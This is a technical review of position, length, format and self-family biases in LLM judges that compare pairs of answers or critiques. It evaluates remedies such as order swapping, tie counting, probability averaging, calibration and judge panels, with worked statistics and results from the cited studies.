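*PRIMEAPE* tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in both orders. On average, 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of cases, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The remaining 16% or so must have been a tie in one order and a preference in the other. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent judge, at 87.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B the least, at 31.1%.

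The researchers also calculated a position score, which is 1 if a judge always chooses the first slot and −1 if it always chooses the second. The average was 0.14. The score was highest when judges compared answers on relevance (0.20) and lowest on naturalness (0.06), so asking the same judge a different question about the same two answers can change how much position matters. The score was 0.20 to 0.21 in English, Norwegian and Spanish, and 0.07 to 0.09 in Hindi, Yoruba and French. Language may not be the reason for this difference, because the English set had many more tasks and used answers from older models.

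A position score near zero doesn't guarantee consistency. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but kept only 68.1% of its verdicts after the swap. Since each judge saw each prompt only once in each order, the data can't show whether the other 32% changed by chance or because the judge favored the first position on some prompts and the second on others.

### A judge that order barely affected

Some judgments depend very little on order. In Byun, Wang and colleagues' *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 decided whether two biological hypotheses described the same mechanism. Reversing the order changed only 5 of 180 decisions, or 3%. Repeating the same prompt at temperature zero changed none, so the five changes were unlikely to be random.

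The researchers then tried three versions of the instructions on another set of pairs, in which one hypothesis was an edited copy of the other. Reversing the order changed seven decisions (5.6%) with each version, but mostly on different pairs. The two detailed versions had two affected pairs in common, and neither shared any with the version that gave no criteria. Order may therefore affect the decision on a pair under one prompt but not under another.

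This judge had an easier task than choosing the better critique. The verdicts "same" and "different" don't favour either slot, so even a strong bias toward the first item couldn't directly determine the verdict. The 3% figure shows that order can have almost no effect on a judge's verdicts on some tasks, but the same model might be less consistent if it had to pick a winner.

### When position bias looks like poor judgment

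Researchers who combine verdicts from several judges sometimes estimate each judge's *sensitivity*, or how strongly its verdicts respond to differences in quality, and may then give insensitive judges less weight or drop them. In the formula above, sensitivity multiplies the quality gap *g*. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) shows that leaving out *d* makes a judge with a strong pull look less sensitive than it is, even if every pair appears in both orders.

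A judge with a sensitivity of 1 and a pull of 4.6 would choose the first of two equally good critiques 99% of the time. If the gap is 3, the judge chooses the better critique almost every time when it comes first but only 17% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 58%. Without the pull, the judge would choose it 95% of the time. A model that ignores position uses only the 58% average, so its results would suggest that the judge can hardly tell the critiques apart.

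When the items are close in quality, Liu and colleagues find that

apparent sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

where *D* is the chance of choosing the first of two equally good items minus the chance of choosing the second. For the earlier judge with a pull of 0.5, *D* is 0.24 and the loss is only 6%. A judge that picks the first item 90% of the time has a *D* of 0.8 and loses 64%.

Liu and colleagues checked this on data from 18 judges comparing answers. They used 594 prompts to estimate each judge's pull, then used 198 others to estimate its sensitivity with and without a correction for position. They could calculate the ratio of the two sensitivities for 15 judges, and it closely matched the prediction (the correlation was 0.99 on a logarithmic scale). Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 with the correction. On MT-Bench, the correction moved GPT-4 above Claude v1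 to first place among the models being judged, which agrees with human votes.

The most extreme judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons. It ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity when the statistical model did not include position. Including position didn't help, since the judge's estimated sensitivity on the 198 prompts was then zero. It may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or its preference for the first answer may be so strong that its verdicts almost never show whether it can.

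## Swapping the order and discarding inconsistent verdicts

A common defence against position bias is to run the same comparison twice, swapping the order of the two critiques the second time, and keep the verdict only if the same critique wins both times. At least five other remedies exist, and they differ in the resources they need and in how they affect the data. The experiments in this section compare answers and similar items, such as essays and edited images, so they are indirect evidence about critiques, but the arithmetic applies to critiques as well.

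| Procedure | Model calls per comparison | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the order | 1 | Each verdict is as unreliable as before |
| Ask in both orders and keep only consistent verdicts | 2 | Loses every comparison whose verdict changes |
| Ask in both orders and count disagreement as a tie | 2 | Keeps every comparison, but many have no winner |
| Average the judge's probabilities over both orders | 2 | Requires access to the probabilities |
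| Correct the probabilities with CalibraEval | 1, plus 2 more for each comparison in a calibration sample | Requires the probabilities and applies one correction to every comparison |
| Take a majority of *k* votes | *k* | Can strengthen position bias if the order never changes |

Randomising the order of the two critiques is enough when only a critic's overall win rate matters. With a fixed budget and plenty of programs to critique, judging twice as many pairs once each will usually give a more precise win rate than judging each pair in both orders, unless the judge strongly favours one position. But if the verdicts will be used as training data, randomising is not enough, because it doesn't correct wrong labels on individual pairs.

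### What the consistency filter does

In the logistic model from the previous section, with a pull of 0.5 toward the first slot and a quality gap of 0.3, the better critique wins 69% of the time in first place and 45% in second. If the two runs are independent, the judge picks the better critique in both orders 31% of the time (0.69 × 0.45) and the worse one in both orders 17% of the time (0.31 × 0.55). The filter therefore keeps about 48% of comparisons, and 65% of the verdicts it keeps are right.

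| Quality gap | Right with one call in random order | Share that survives the filter | Right among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 48% | 65% |
| 1 | 72% | 58% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 90% | 99.8% |

The filter improves the labels in every row, but it also removes a much larger share of close pairs than of distant ones. If half the pairs start with a gap of 0.3 and half with a gap of 3, only about 35% of the remaining pairs are close. Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 87%, but it would have reached only 82% if the mix of pairs had stayed the same, so nearly half of the apparent improvement comes from dropping hard cases.

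The pull toward the first slot affects how many verdicts survive, but not how accurate they are. To see why, multiply the odds of a right verdict in the two orders:

odds that a surviving verdict is right = e^(g + d) × e^(g − d) = e^(2g)

The *d* cancels, so with a gap of 0.3, a judge with no pull and one with a pull of 2 would both be right on 65% of the comparisons they kept, though the first would keep 51% and the second 22%. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from requiring two votes to agree, which would help an unbiased judge just as much.

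The formula also shows that filtering exaggerates differences between critics. If every comparison between two critics has a gap of 0.3, the correct Elo difference is about 52 points, but fitting a Bradley-Terry model only to the consistent verdicts would give about 104, though the order of the critics would stay the same.

Real runs aren't fully independent. In this example, a judge that always returns its more likely verdict would keep every pair with a gap above 0.5 and discard every pair with a smaller gap. The calculation also assumes that the judge makes mistakes only because of chance and position. If it misunderstands a critique the same way both times, the wrong verdict passes the filter.

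There is good evidence that the filter mostly removes close pairs. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality, in both orders. Human ratings determined how far apart the two texts in each pair were. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 9% and 46%, so the filter would have discarded most of its easy comparisons as well.

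Brocai and Becker argue that losing close pairs does little harm to a ranking, because misjudging them barely changes it. Gemma-3-4B was consistent on 22% of the school texts and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, yet their rankings matched the teachers' about equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Both rankings counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

That is reassuring for anyone ranking critics of very different ability, but less so for anyone comparing two strong critics that usually find the same bugs, since most of those comparisons will be close. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as models improve. The argument also doesn't carry over directly to training, where a critic may need to learn the distinctions that the filter removes, such as whether an extra false claim spoils an otherwise good critique.

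### Counting disagreement as a tie

The alternative is to keep the inconsistent comparisons and give each critique half a win. For the close pair, the judge is right in both orders 31% of the time and splits its verdicts 52% of the time, so the better critique scores 31 + 26 = 57%. This is the same as its average score from single calls in random order. Counting split verdicts as ties doesn't exaggerate the margin as discarding them does, but it also doesn't make the better critique win more often.

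Whether the rule appears to help depends on how the benchmark scores ties. Soumik (2026), in a separate paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested the rule on paired answers from MT-Bench, where the human labels include ties, and LLMBar, where one answer is always clearly better and a tie therefore counts as a mistake. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
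|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Soumik concludes that swapping the order discards correct verdicts when one answer is plainly better, and recommends against it for such material. Swapping does discard individual correct verdicts, but the size of the loss comes from the scoring of ties. Half marks for a tie would have roughly cancelled the loss, provided the judges were about equally accurate in both orders.

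With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs. Also asking for step-by-step analysis and scores on five criteria cut this to 12.5% and raised agreement with people to 69.5%. On LLMBar, Claude reached 87.0% with step-by-step analysis in a single order, well above its best result with a swap. It seems sensible to improve the prompt before paying for a second call.

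A strict filter also discards comparisons in which the judge prefers one item in one order and calls a tie in the other. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that judge edited images, also tests a lenient rule that keeps the winner in such cases and leaves only outright reversals unresolved. For one of its judges, qwen3.5, 60.9% of verdicts reversed after a swap, compared with 10.5% on an identical rerun, so the strict filter discarded most of that judge's comparisons.

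Graded verdicts preserve more information. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes "first much better" as +2, "first slightly better" as +1, a tie as 0, and preferences for the second item as −1 and −2. Let v₁ be the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap. Then

preference for the item originally first = (v₁ − v₂) / 2

preference for the first slot = (v₁ + v₂) / 2

Suppose a judge calls critique A much better when A comes first (+2 for A), then calls critique B slightly better when B comes first (+1 for B). Its preference for A is half the difference between the grades, 0.5, and its preference for the first slot is half their sum, 1.5. A filter for inconsistent verdicts would discard the comparison, but the grades suggest that A is a little better. The method treats the steps between grades as equal, and it becomes less accurate when a preference is too strong for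 the scale to record in full.

### Averaging probabilities over both orders

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, including "A" and "B" when it is about to give its verdict. Suppose the judge gives critique A a 90% probability when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The most likely verdict changes after the swap, but the average for A is 65%, so averaging selects A. In the logistic model, the better critique's average is always above one half, however strongly the judge favors one position. Averaging could then label even the closest pairs correctly, as long as the probabilities were exact and the judge was right about which critique was better.

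Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on pairs of answers with known preferences. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a short explanation and then chose the first answer, the second or a tie. When they took its most likely verdict in each order and combined the two, it scored 56.7% on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench, with ties counted as half correct. When they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, it scored 73.1% and 78.1%.

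This is a very large gain from the same two calls. The two methods always give the same result when both orders agree, so the whole gain came from comparisons that a filter would have discarded. Inconsistent verdicts can evidently contain a lot of information about which answer is better.

The gain was much smaller for a stronger judge. In a simpler format without ties, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.4% to 88.6% when it wrote an explanation first, and from 89.7% to 90.5% when it didn't. Written reasoning tends to settle the verdict before the model states it, which leaves little uncertainty to average. The typical spread of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a judge that reasons at length, running each order several times and counting the verdicts may estimate the probabilities better,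 though it requires more model calls.

Picking a winner when the average is nearly even also makes the labels overconfident. On RewardBench, the squared error of Llama's verdicts rose from 0.240 to 0.265 when Wang and colleagues averaged before picking a winner, even though accuracy improved. The error fell to 0.222 when they kept the average as the result. A team training a critic could likewise record "65% for A" instead of a win for A.

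Even after averaging over both orders, a strong pull toward one position can still make a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout's estimated sensitivity after averaging was 54% of the value they got by including position in the statistical model.

### CalibraEval: a correction without labels

If a judge has the same bias in most comparisons, we should be able to measure it on a sample and correct for it in the rest. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without using labels for which answers are better. It also accounts for a preference for the letter "A" itself, separate from any preference for the first slot.

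For each comparison in the sample, the judge sees three versions of the prompt, and the researchers record the probability of the verdict "A":

1. Critique 1 comes first with the label A, and critique 2 comes second with the label B.
2. The critiques keep their labels but change places, so B comes before A.
3. Critique 2 comes first with the label A, and critique 1 comes second with the label B.

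Call these probabilities s₀, s₁ and s₂. An unbiased judge would have s₀ = s₁, because A means critique 1 in both cases. It would also have s₀ + s₂ = 1, because A means critique 1 in one prompt and critique 2 in the other. CalibraEval looks for a function *g* that makes the corrected probabilities satisfy both conditions as closely as possible, by minimising the sum over the sample of

[g(s₀) + g(s₂) − 1]² + [g(s₀) − g(s₁)]² − λ[g(s₀) − g(s₂)]²

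Without the last term, the procedure could satisfy both conditions perfectly by setting every probability to 0.5. The term rewards verdicts that depend on which critique has the label, and Li and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.5. They also require *g* to preserve order, so a higher original probability never becomes a lower corrected one.

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The judge prefers whichever critique is labelled A. A function that changed 0.60 to 0.40, and both 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.60, would satisfy the two conditions and favour critique 1 in all three prompts. Once the researchers have fitted *g* to the sample, they interpolate between its values, and each new comparison needs only one call. With 1,000 comparisons and a sample of 100, this takes 1,200 calls, compared with 2,000 for a full swap.

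Li and colleagues tested six models on three sets of paired answers. On RewardBench, ChatGPT's agreement among verdicts from differently arranged prompts rose from 0.20 to 0.32 (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and its accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.1%. GPT-4o's agreement started at 0.83 and rose by less than 0.01. Most of these experiments used the whole test set as the sample, but a tenth of it produced more than 85% of ChatGPT's improvement. Simply telling the judge to ignore position and labels lowered average agreement for five of the six models.

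The small gain for GPT-4o may reflect a limit of the method. It corrects every comparison with the same function, so it can't help much if a judge favours the first slot on some questions and the second on others, as GPT-4 seemed to do on MT-Bench. The procedure also optimises agreement among prompts, so the modest gains in accuracy are more convincing evidence than the improved agreement.

### Repeated votes in different orders

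Repeated votes help only if the order varies. Yagubyan's judges needed 11 votes on average for a stable verdict. In the logistic example, when two critiques are close in quality, a majority of 11 votes picks the better one 37% of the time if it always comes second, but 68% of the time if the order is shuffled before each vote.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, compared the two approaches directly. Judges saw four answers to a question at once and had to pick the most factually reliable one. The researchers ran the same prompt several times, combined the scores and rankings, and measured accuracy on 300 questions.

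| Procedure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Seven calls, same order | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| Three calls, different orders | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| Seven calls, different orders | 89.3% | 88.0% |

Repeating the judgment in the same order brought almost no improvement. Swapping the order helped both judges, though a gain of three percentage points is only about ten questions. A pairwise version on another benchmark improved each model by about three points, but it also had the judge work out the correct answer before overruling its first verdict, so the swap alone may not explain the gains.

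Huang and colleagues also give a bound on the error. If each vote is right with probability *q* greater than one half, and the votes are independent, a majority of *k* votes is wrong with a probability of at most

e^(−2k(q − 1/2)²)

The bound on the probability that the majority is wrong falls quickly as votes are added if the judge is good, but it is too loose to be useful for close pairs. With 11 votes that are each right 57% of the time, the bound is 90%, while the true probability is 32%. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that votes from one model tend to share errors, and more votes can't correct an error that all of them share.

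### Filtering single criteria in CriterAlign

A filter can discard individual criteria instead of whole comparisons. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) predicts which of two programs people prefer. A model first writes criteria for the task, such as whether a game responds to the keyboard. A judge then compares the programs on each criterion in both orders, and the system drops any criterion whose verdict changes. A final judge sees the remaining verdicts and picks the better program or calls a tie. Applied to critiques, this method might drop an unstable verdict on clarity but keep a stable one on whether the critique found the security hole.

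Before the filter, 44.4% of the verdicts on single criteria favoured the first program and 31.5% favoured the second, a lead of 12.9 percentage points for the first slot. Afterwards, 40.3% favoured the first and 42.0% the second, a lead of 1.7 points for the second. A verdict survives only if it is the same in both orders, so slot preference can't directly affect the balance among the survivors. The procedure therefore more or less guarantees this correction, which doesn't show that the remaining verdicts are right.

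The reported counts are inconsistent. The paper gives 75,177 verdicts before filtering and 55,511 after, a loss of 19,666 (26%), but it also states that the filter removed 25,464 (34%), which would have left 49,713. It doesn't explain the difference. The first pair of counts, combined with the percentages above, implies that the filter removed about a third of the verdicts for the first program and fewer than 2% of those for the second. Verdicts against a judge's own lean should survive more often, but 2% is surprisingly low, so the overall share removed is best given as roughly a quarter to a third. Of the comparisons, 92.9% lost at least one criterion.

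Accuracy is a better test. On 3,785 pairs of programs, adding the filter raised agreement with human preferences from 63.6% to 64.6%, or about 38 more pairs. That is a small gain for judging every criterion twice, and some of it could be chance. The complete system reached 66.3%, helped by written guidance about what people tend to value.

Comparing the programs instead of scoring them separately made a larger difference. When the judge checked each program separately against the criteria and the system compared weighted totals, accuracy was 55.0%, lower than the 60.4% from asking which program was better. When the judge compared the programs on each criterion, accuracy was 61.8%. This method also replaced the weighted sum with a model that considered all the verdicts, but giving the separate scores to such a model produced only 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt. The separate scores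 were only "yes" or "no", though, so a finer scale might have narrowed the gap.

### How the filter tripled an estimated bias

Filtering can also distort a study's conclusions. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) examined whether judges favour answers from their own family of models. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and gave 9,312 verdicts. When the two orders produced different verdicts, each answer got half a win. The average bias toward a judge's own family was 0.067 (6.7 percentage points of extra support) with this scoring, but 0.211 when the researchers kept only the consistent comparisons.

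Arithmetic explains much of the increase. An inconsistent comparison adds nothing to the measured bias in either direction, so including it pulls the average toward zero. The verdict reversed in 55.4% of comparisons, so if reversals had been spread evenly, dropping them would have raised the bias from 0.067 to 0.15 (0.067 / 0.446). The same happens in the logistic example, where dividing a 7-point lead over an even split by the 48% of comparisons that remain gives a lead of about 15 points.

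The rest of the increase must come from changes in the mix of comparisons and judges. Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of comparisons, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%, so the filtered data contained nearly three times as many verdicts from Qwen as from Gemma. The original estimate fell from 0.067 to 0.037 when the researchers removed Qwen as a judge.

Awuni and colleagues don't treat 0.211 as a corrected estimate or an upper limit. The smaller figure isn't the "true" bias either, because any real family preference in the reversed comparisons was counted as ties. The evidence that some bias exists is much stronger than the evidence about its size. The same would apply to a study of whether judges prefer critiques written by their own family.

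### What to report

Suppose a judge that can call ties compares critics X and Y on 200 programs, in both orders, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 70 |
| Y wins in both orders | 40 |
| The winner reverses | 70 |
| A tie in one order only | 12 |
| A tie in both orders | 8 |

With a strict filter, X wins 70 of the 110 remaining comparisons, or 64%. If the discarded comparisons count as ties instead, X scores 57.5%. Reporting only the 64% omits that the judge found a consistent winner in just over half of all comparisons. Papers should report both results and the share discarded.

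The reasons for discarding verdicts also matter. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* distinguishes reversals (35%), comparisons with a consistent winner (55%) and ties in both orders (4%). A high rate of stable ties suggests that the critiques are close or that the judge can't distinguish them, while a high rate of reversals suggests that chance or position is affecting the verdicts. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of model-written research ideas, publishes its order-sensitive comparisons as a separate result, since an average would hide which cases the judge couldn't settle. A similar list for critiques would show where human judgment is most needed.

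Reports should give consistency for each judge separately, because an average over Gemma and Qwen describes neither. In a forced choice, a reversal rate above 50% suggests position bias. If a judge picks the better item with the same probability *p* in both orders, independently each time, it reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half. Chance alone therefore can't explain Gemma's 78.8%. A rate below 50% doesn't rule out position bias, since a mild bias could produce it too. If the closeness of the items can be measured independently, consistency on easy pairs is the most useful figure. Across Brocai and Becker's 12 combinations of judge and dataset, it correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking, compared with 0.56 for consistency on all pairs.

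The analysis should count the 200 programs as 200 comparisons, not 400, because two verdicts on the same critiques aren't independent evidence about the critics. The raw records should keep the order in which the critiques appeared, because position bias can't be estimated without it. Filtering can also leave one critic with no losses, and its Bradley-Terry score then has no finite value. *What Proves You Wrong* sets a rule for this in advance and reports only the ranking when it happens.

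## Errors that survive the swap

Swapping the order of two critiques can expose a judge that favours whichever comes first, but not one that favours the longer critique, because length doesn't change with position. A confident tone, neat formatting and a high score also stay with a critique in either position. A judge swayed by any of these features may choose the same critique in both orders, and the consistency filter then keeps the verdict even if it is wrong.

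The logistic model from the earlier sections shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the better critique has a quality gap of 0.3 in its favour, but the other is longer, and the judge's liking for length is worth 0.5. With a pull of 0.5 toward the first slot, the better critique's chances are

when first: 1 / (1 + e^−(0.3 − 0.5 + 0.5)) = 57%

when second: 1 / (1 + e^−(0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5)) = 33%

A single call in random order is right 45% of the time. When the judge runs independently in each order, it picks the better critique both times in 19% of cases and the worse one both times in 28%, so only 40% of the verdicts that pass the filter are right. The filter makes the labels less accurate because it removes the effect of position from the surviving verdicts but strengthens any remaining preference, including a preference for length.

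### Length, formatting and tone

There is little direct evidence on how length affects verdicts about critiques. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a benchmark that includes critiques of answers about images, used absolute scores, which tended to rise with length. No critic whose critiques averaged under 1,000 in length scored above 8, the score given to the reference critique. The researchers point out that longer critiques often contain fuller reasoning, so the judge may have been rewarding content as well as length.

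Studies of answers and summaries separate the two somewhat better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, judges saw every pair in both orders, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons. Winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models rewrite their summaries until their word counts were close to a target. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Rewriting could also have changed the content, so length may not explain the whole drop.

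Formatting can have a similar effect. Soumik compared answers with and without markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points, and averaged the verdicts over both positions. People chose the formatted version 57% of the time. Four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

Tone also affects verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate's wording more assertive shifted verdict probabilities by 0.04 to 0.11 with an ordinary prompt. One alternative prompting method almost removed the effect, and another increased it to between 0.08 and 0.14.

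Familiar features in a text may also influence a judge. *PRIMEAPE* averaged verdicts over both orders and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model family more than people and unrelated judges did.

Correcting for these features requires information that a swap doesn't provide. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a majority vote over both orders did no better than an uncorrected judge (0.61 for each), while a correction for length reached 0.85. In a further test, a correction for length and format, fitted using known labels, raised agreement with those labels from 0.58 to 0.86 on one set of answers designed to mislead judges and from 0.63 to 0.80 on another. On a more natural set, where length was a legitimate sign of quality, agreement hardly changed (0.94 to 0.93).

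Length is often a legitimate sign of quality in critiques, since a longer critique may report another real bug. A fixed penalty on length could therefore favour critics that leave out real problems. Someone has to check a sample of critiques to find out how much of the judge's preference for length is justified.

### Meta-Rewarding, step by step

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta, describes an attempt to train a judge on its own pairwise verdicts. One model, Llama 3 8B, wrote responses to prompts, judged them, and then compared its judgments. Each judgment contained written reasoning and a score out of 5, so it was in effect a critique, and the experiment is direct evidence about comparing critiques.

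For each prompt, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model wrote seven responses and judged each one 11 times. Its wording was partly random, so the scores could differ.
2. The researchers selected the response whose scores varied most, since this was where the judge seemed least certain.
3. The model compared the judgments of that response in pairs, in both orders. Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, or 110 comparisons.
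4. The researchers weighted wins according to the slot in which they occurred and entered them in a table, the "battle matrix".
5. They fitted an Elo score to each judgment. The highest-scoring judgment became the preferred one in a training pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one.
6. They dropped the pair if the preferred judgment was too long. The limit was 1,100 in the first round and 1,000 in the second (presumably characters).

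The last step was necessary because the model tended to prefer longer judgments even after the swap.

The weights in step 4 give less credit for winning in the favoured slot:

weight for a first-slot win = second-slot wins / all wins

weight for a second-slot win = first-slot wins / all wins

If the first slot wins 60 comparisons and the second wins 40, a first-slot win is worth 40/100 = 0.4 and a second-slot win is worth 60/100 = 0.6. For two judgments X and Y, the matrix then contains these credits:

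| Result of the two comparisons | Credit for X over Y | Credit for Y over X |
|---|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 0 |
| The first slot wins both times | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The second slot wins both times | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| X wins in first place, and the other comparison is a tie | 0.4 | 0 |

A consistent win counts as 1 to 0, whatever the weights are. A reversal counts equally for both sides, so it favours neither judgment and only pulls their scores together. The weights matter more when one of the two comparisons ends in a tie or an unreadable verdict. Otherwise, the method is close to counting reversals as ties.

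The Elo fit finds the scores ε that maximise

sum over all m and n of B_mn × log[ e^(ε_m − ε_n) / (1 + e^(ε_m − ε_n)) ]

where B_mn is the credit for judgment *m* over judgment *n*. This is the Bradley-Terry model with credits in place of counted wins.

Suppose judgment X gives the "/safedir" function 5 out of 5 for being clear and complete, while judgment Y gives it 2 because startswith() lets through the wrong directory. If the model is biased toward high scores, it will choose X whichever order the two appear in. The matrix records this as a 1 to 0 win for X, the same as for a correct verdict, and training makes the model more likely to write judgments like X.

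### What happened after one round

Something like this happened in practice. The researchers measured the model's biases when it compared judgments, before training and again after one round:

| Measure | Before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring judgment wins | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Position bias, all pairs | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Position bias, judgments with the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |
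| Position bias, judgments with different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |

The higher of two scores is sometimes the more accurate one, but it is hard to believe that this is true almost 98% of the time. The model seems to have chosen by score when the scores differed and by position when they didn't.

The paper describes the position figures only as a growing preference for the first slot. They are unlikely to be the first slot's share of wins. If each pair was shown in both orders, there were no ties, and the higher-scored judgment won 97.7% of all comparisons between judgments with different scores, the first slot could have won at most 52.3% of those comparisons, but the reported figure is 56.2%. The position figures may instead be the percentage of pairs whose verdict reversed when the order was swapped, with the 97.7% covering only the remaining pairs. In that case, nearly every verdict that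 stayed the same after the swap favored the higher-scored judgment.

The average score the model gave to a fixed set of responses also rose, from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. The researchers say this drift made the judge less able to tell responses apart, and that the remaining position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. They trained the model on comparisons of judgments only in the first two rounds.

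The comparisons still contained some useful information. The model's agreement with human rankings of answers rose from 62.8% to 66.6% after two rounds, then fell back to about 63%. After four rounds, its answers won 39.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's on a length-adjusted benchmark, compared with 35.5% for a version without judge training. Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, so stronger judges may not develop such extreme biases, but the swap would be no better at catching them if they did.

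### Later attempts

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports a newer experiment of this kind at Google DeepMind. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about a moral dilemma, compared every pair in both orders, and was trained on the results. A pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, and a penalty offset the model's preference for longer arguments. Because the model compared arguments, the experiment is indirect evidence about critiques.

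They first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments with quality scores from people. On the closest pairs, its consistent verdicts matched the human preference only 55% of the time. A much larger Gemma model reversed its verdict on only 17% of these pairs, compared with 35% for the small judge, but its consistent verdicts matched the human preference just 57% of the time. People barely preferred one argument to the other in these pairs, so noise in the human scores could explain some of the mismatch. Where people had a strong preference, both models' consistent verdicts matched it more than 93% of the time.

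After training, the small model reversed its verdict on 38.5% of all pairs, up from 29.9%. Its accuracy hardly changed on the pairs it decided consistently both before and after training (82.4% to 82.2%). Consistency and accuracy diverged again, this time because only consistency fell noticeably.

The length penalty worked only within each group of eight arguments. It removed the advantage of being longer than the other seven but didn't prevent all eight from getting longer together, and the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. Among the stylistic features that changed during training, the reward most favoured words of obligation such as "must" and "should", which became much more common. The trained model sounded more decisive, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

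Other projects check verdicts against something outside the judge. *J1* (2025) rewards a judge for consistency only if it picks the known better answer in both orders, so it earns nothing for being consistently wrong. *AdvancedMathBench* extends the idea to critiques of proofs, rewarding a critic for how closely its reported errors match an expert's. An exact match earns 1, a basic match 0.75 and a poor match 0.5, while a critique with the wrong overall verdict earns 0. A critic can still earn half the reward for a correct verdict with poor reasons, which somewhat weakens the incentive to identify the right errors.

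These methods need labels or expert annotations, which Meta-Rewarding was designed to avoid. *Counsel* (2026) observes that many methods for training judges to write critiques still reward only a correct final verdict. It provides human ratings of the critiques themselves, which developers can use to train a judge of critiques.

### Judges that agree because they share errors

Adding more judges is another remedy, and it works best when the judges make different mistakes. If one judge favors long critiques, the others may outvote it. But several judges may share that bias, or lack the same piece of knowledge. If none of them takes into account that abspath() doesn't follow symbolic links, they may all reject a correct critique of the "/safedir" function, whichever order the two critiques are shown in.

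Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when comparing answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. They converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

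where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges therefore provide about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. They come from different companies, so using different providers is not enough to make judges' errors independent.

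The accuracy of the judges matters as well as their independence, and a few accurate judges can be better than a larger, more varied panel. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In one category, 79% of the samples gave a significant result when they treated every vote as independent, but only 52% did when they treated each pair as a single observation. In 28% of that category's samples, only the first method found a significant difference. That share was 22% for questions about factual accuracy and at most 2% for mathematics and for following precise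 instructions.

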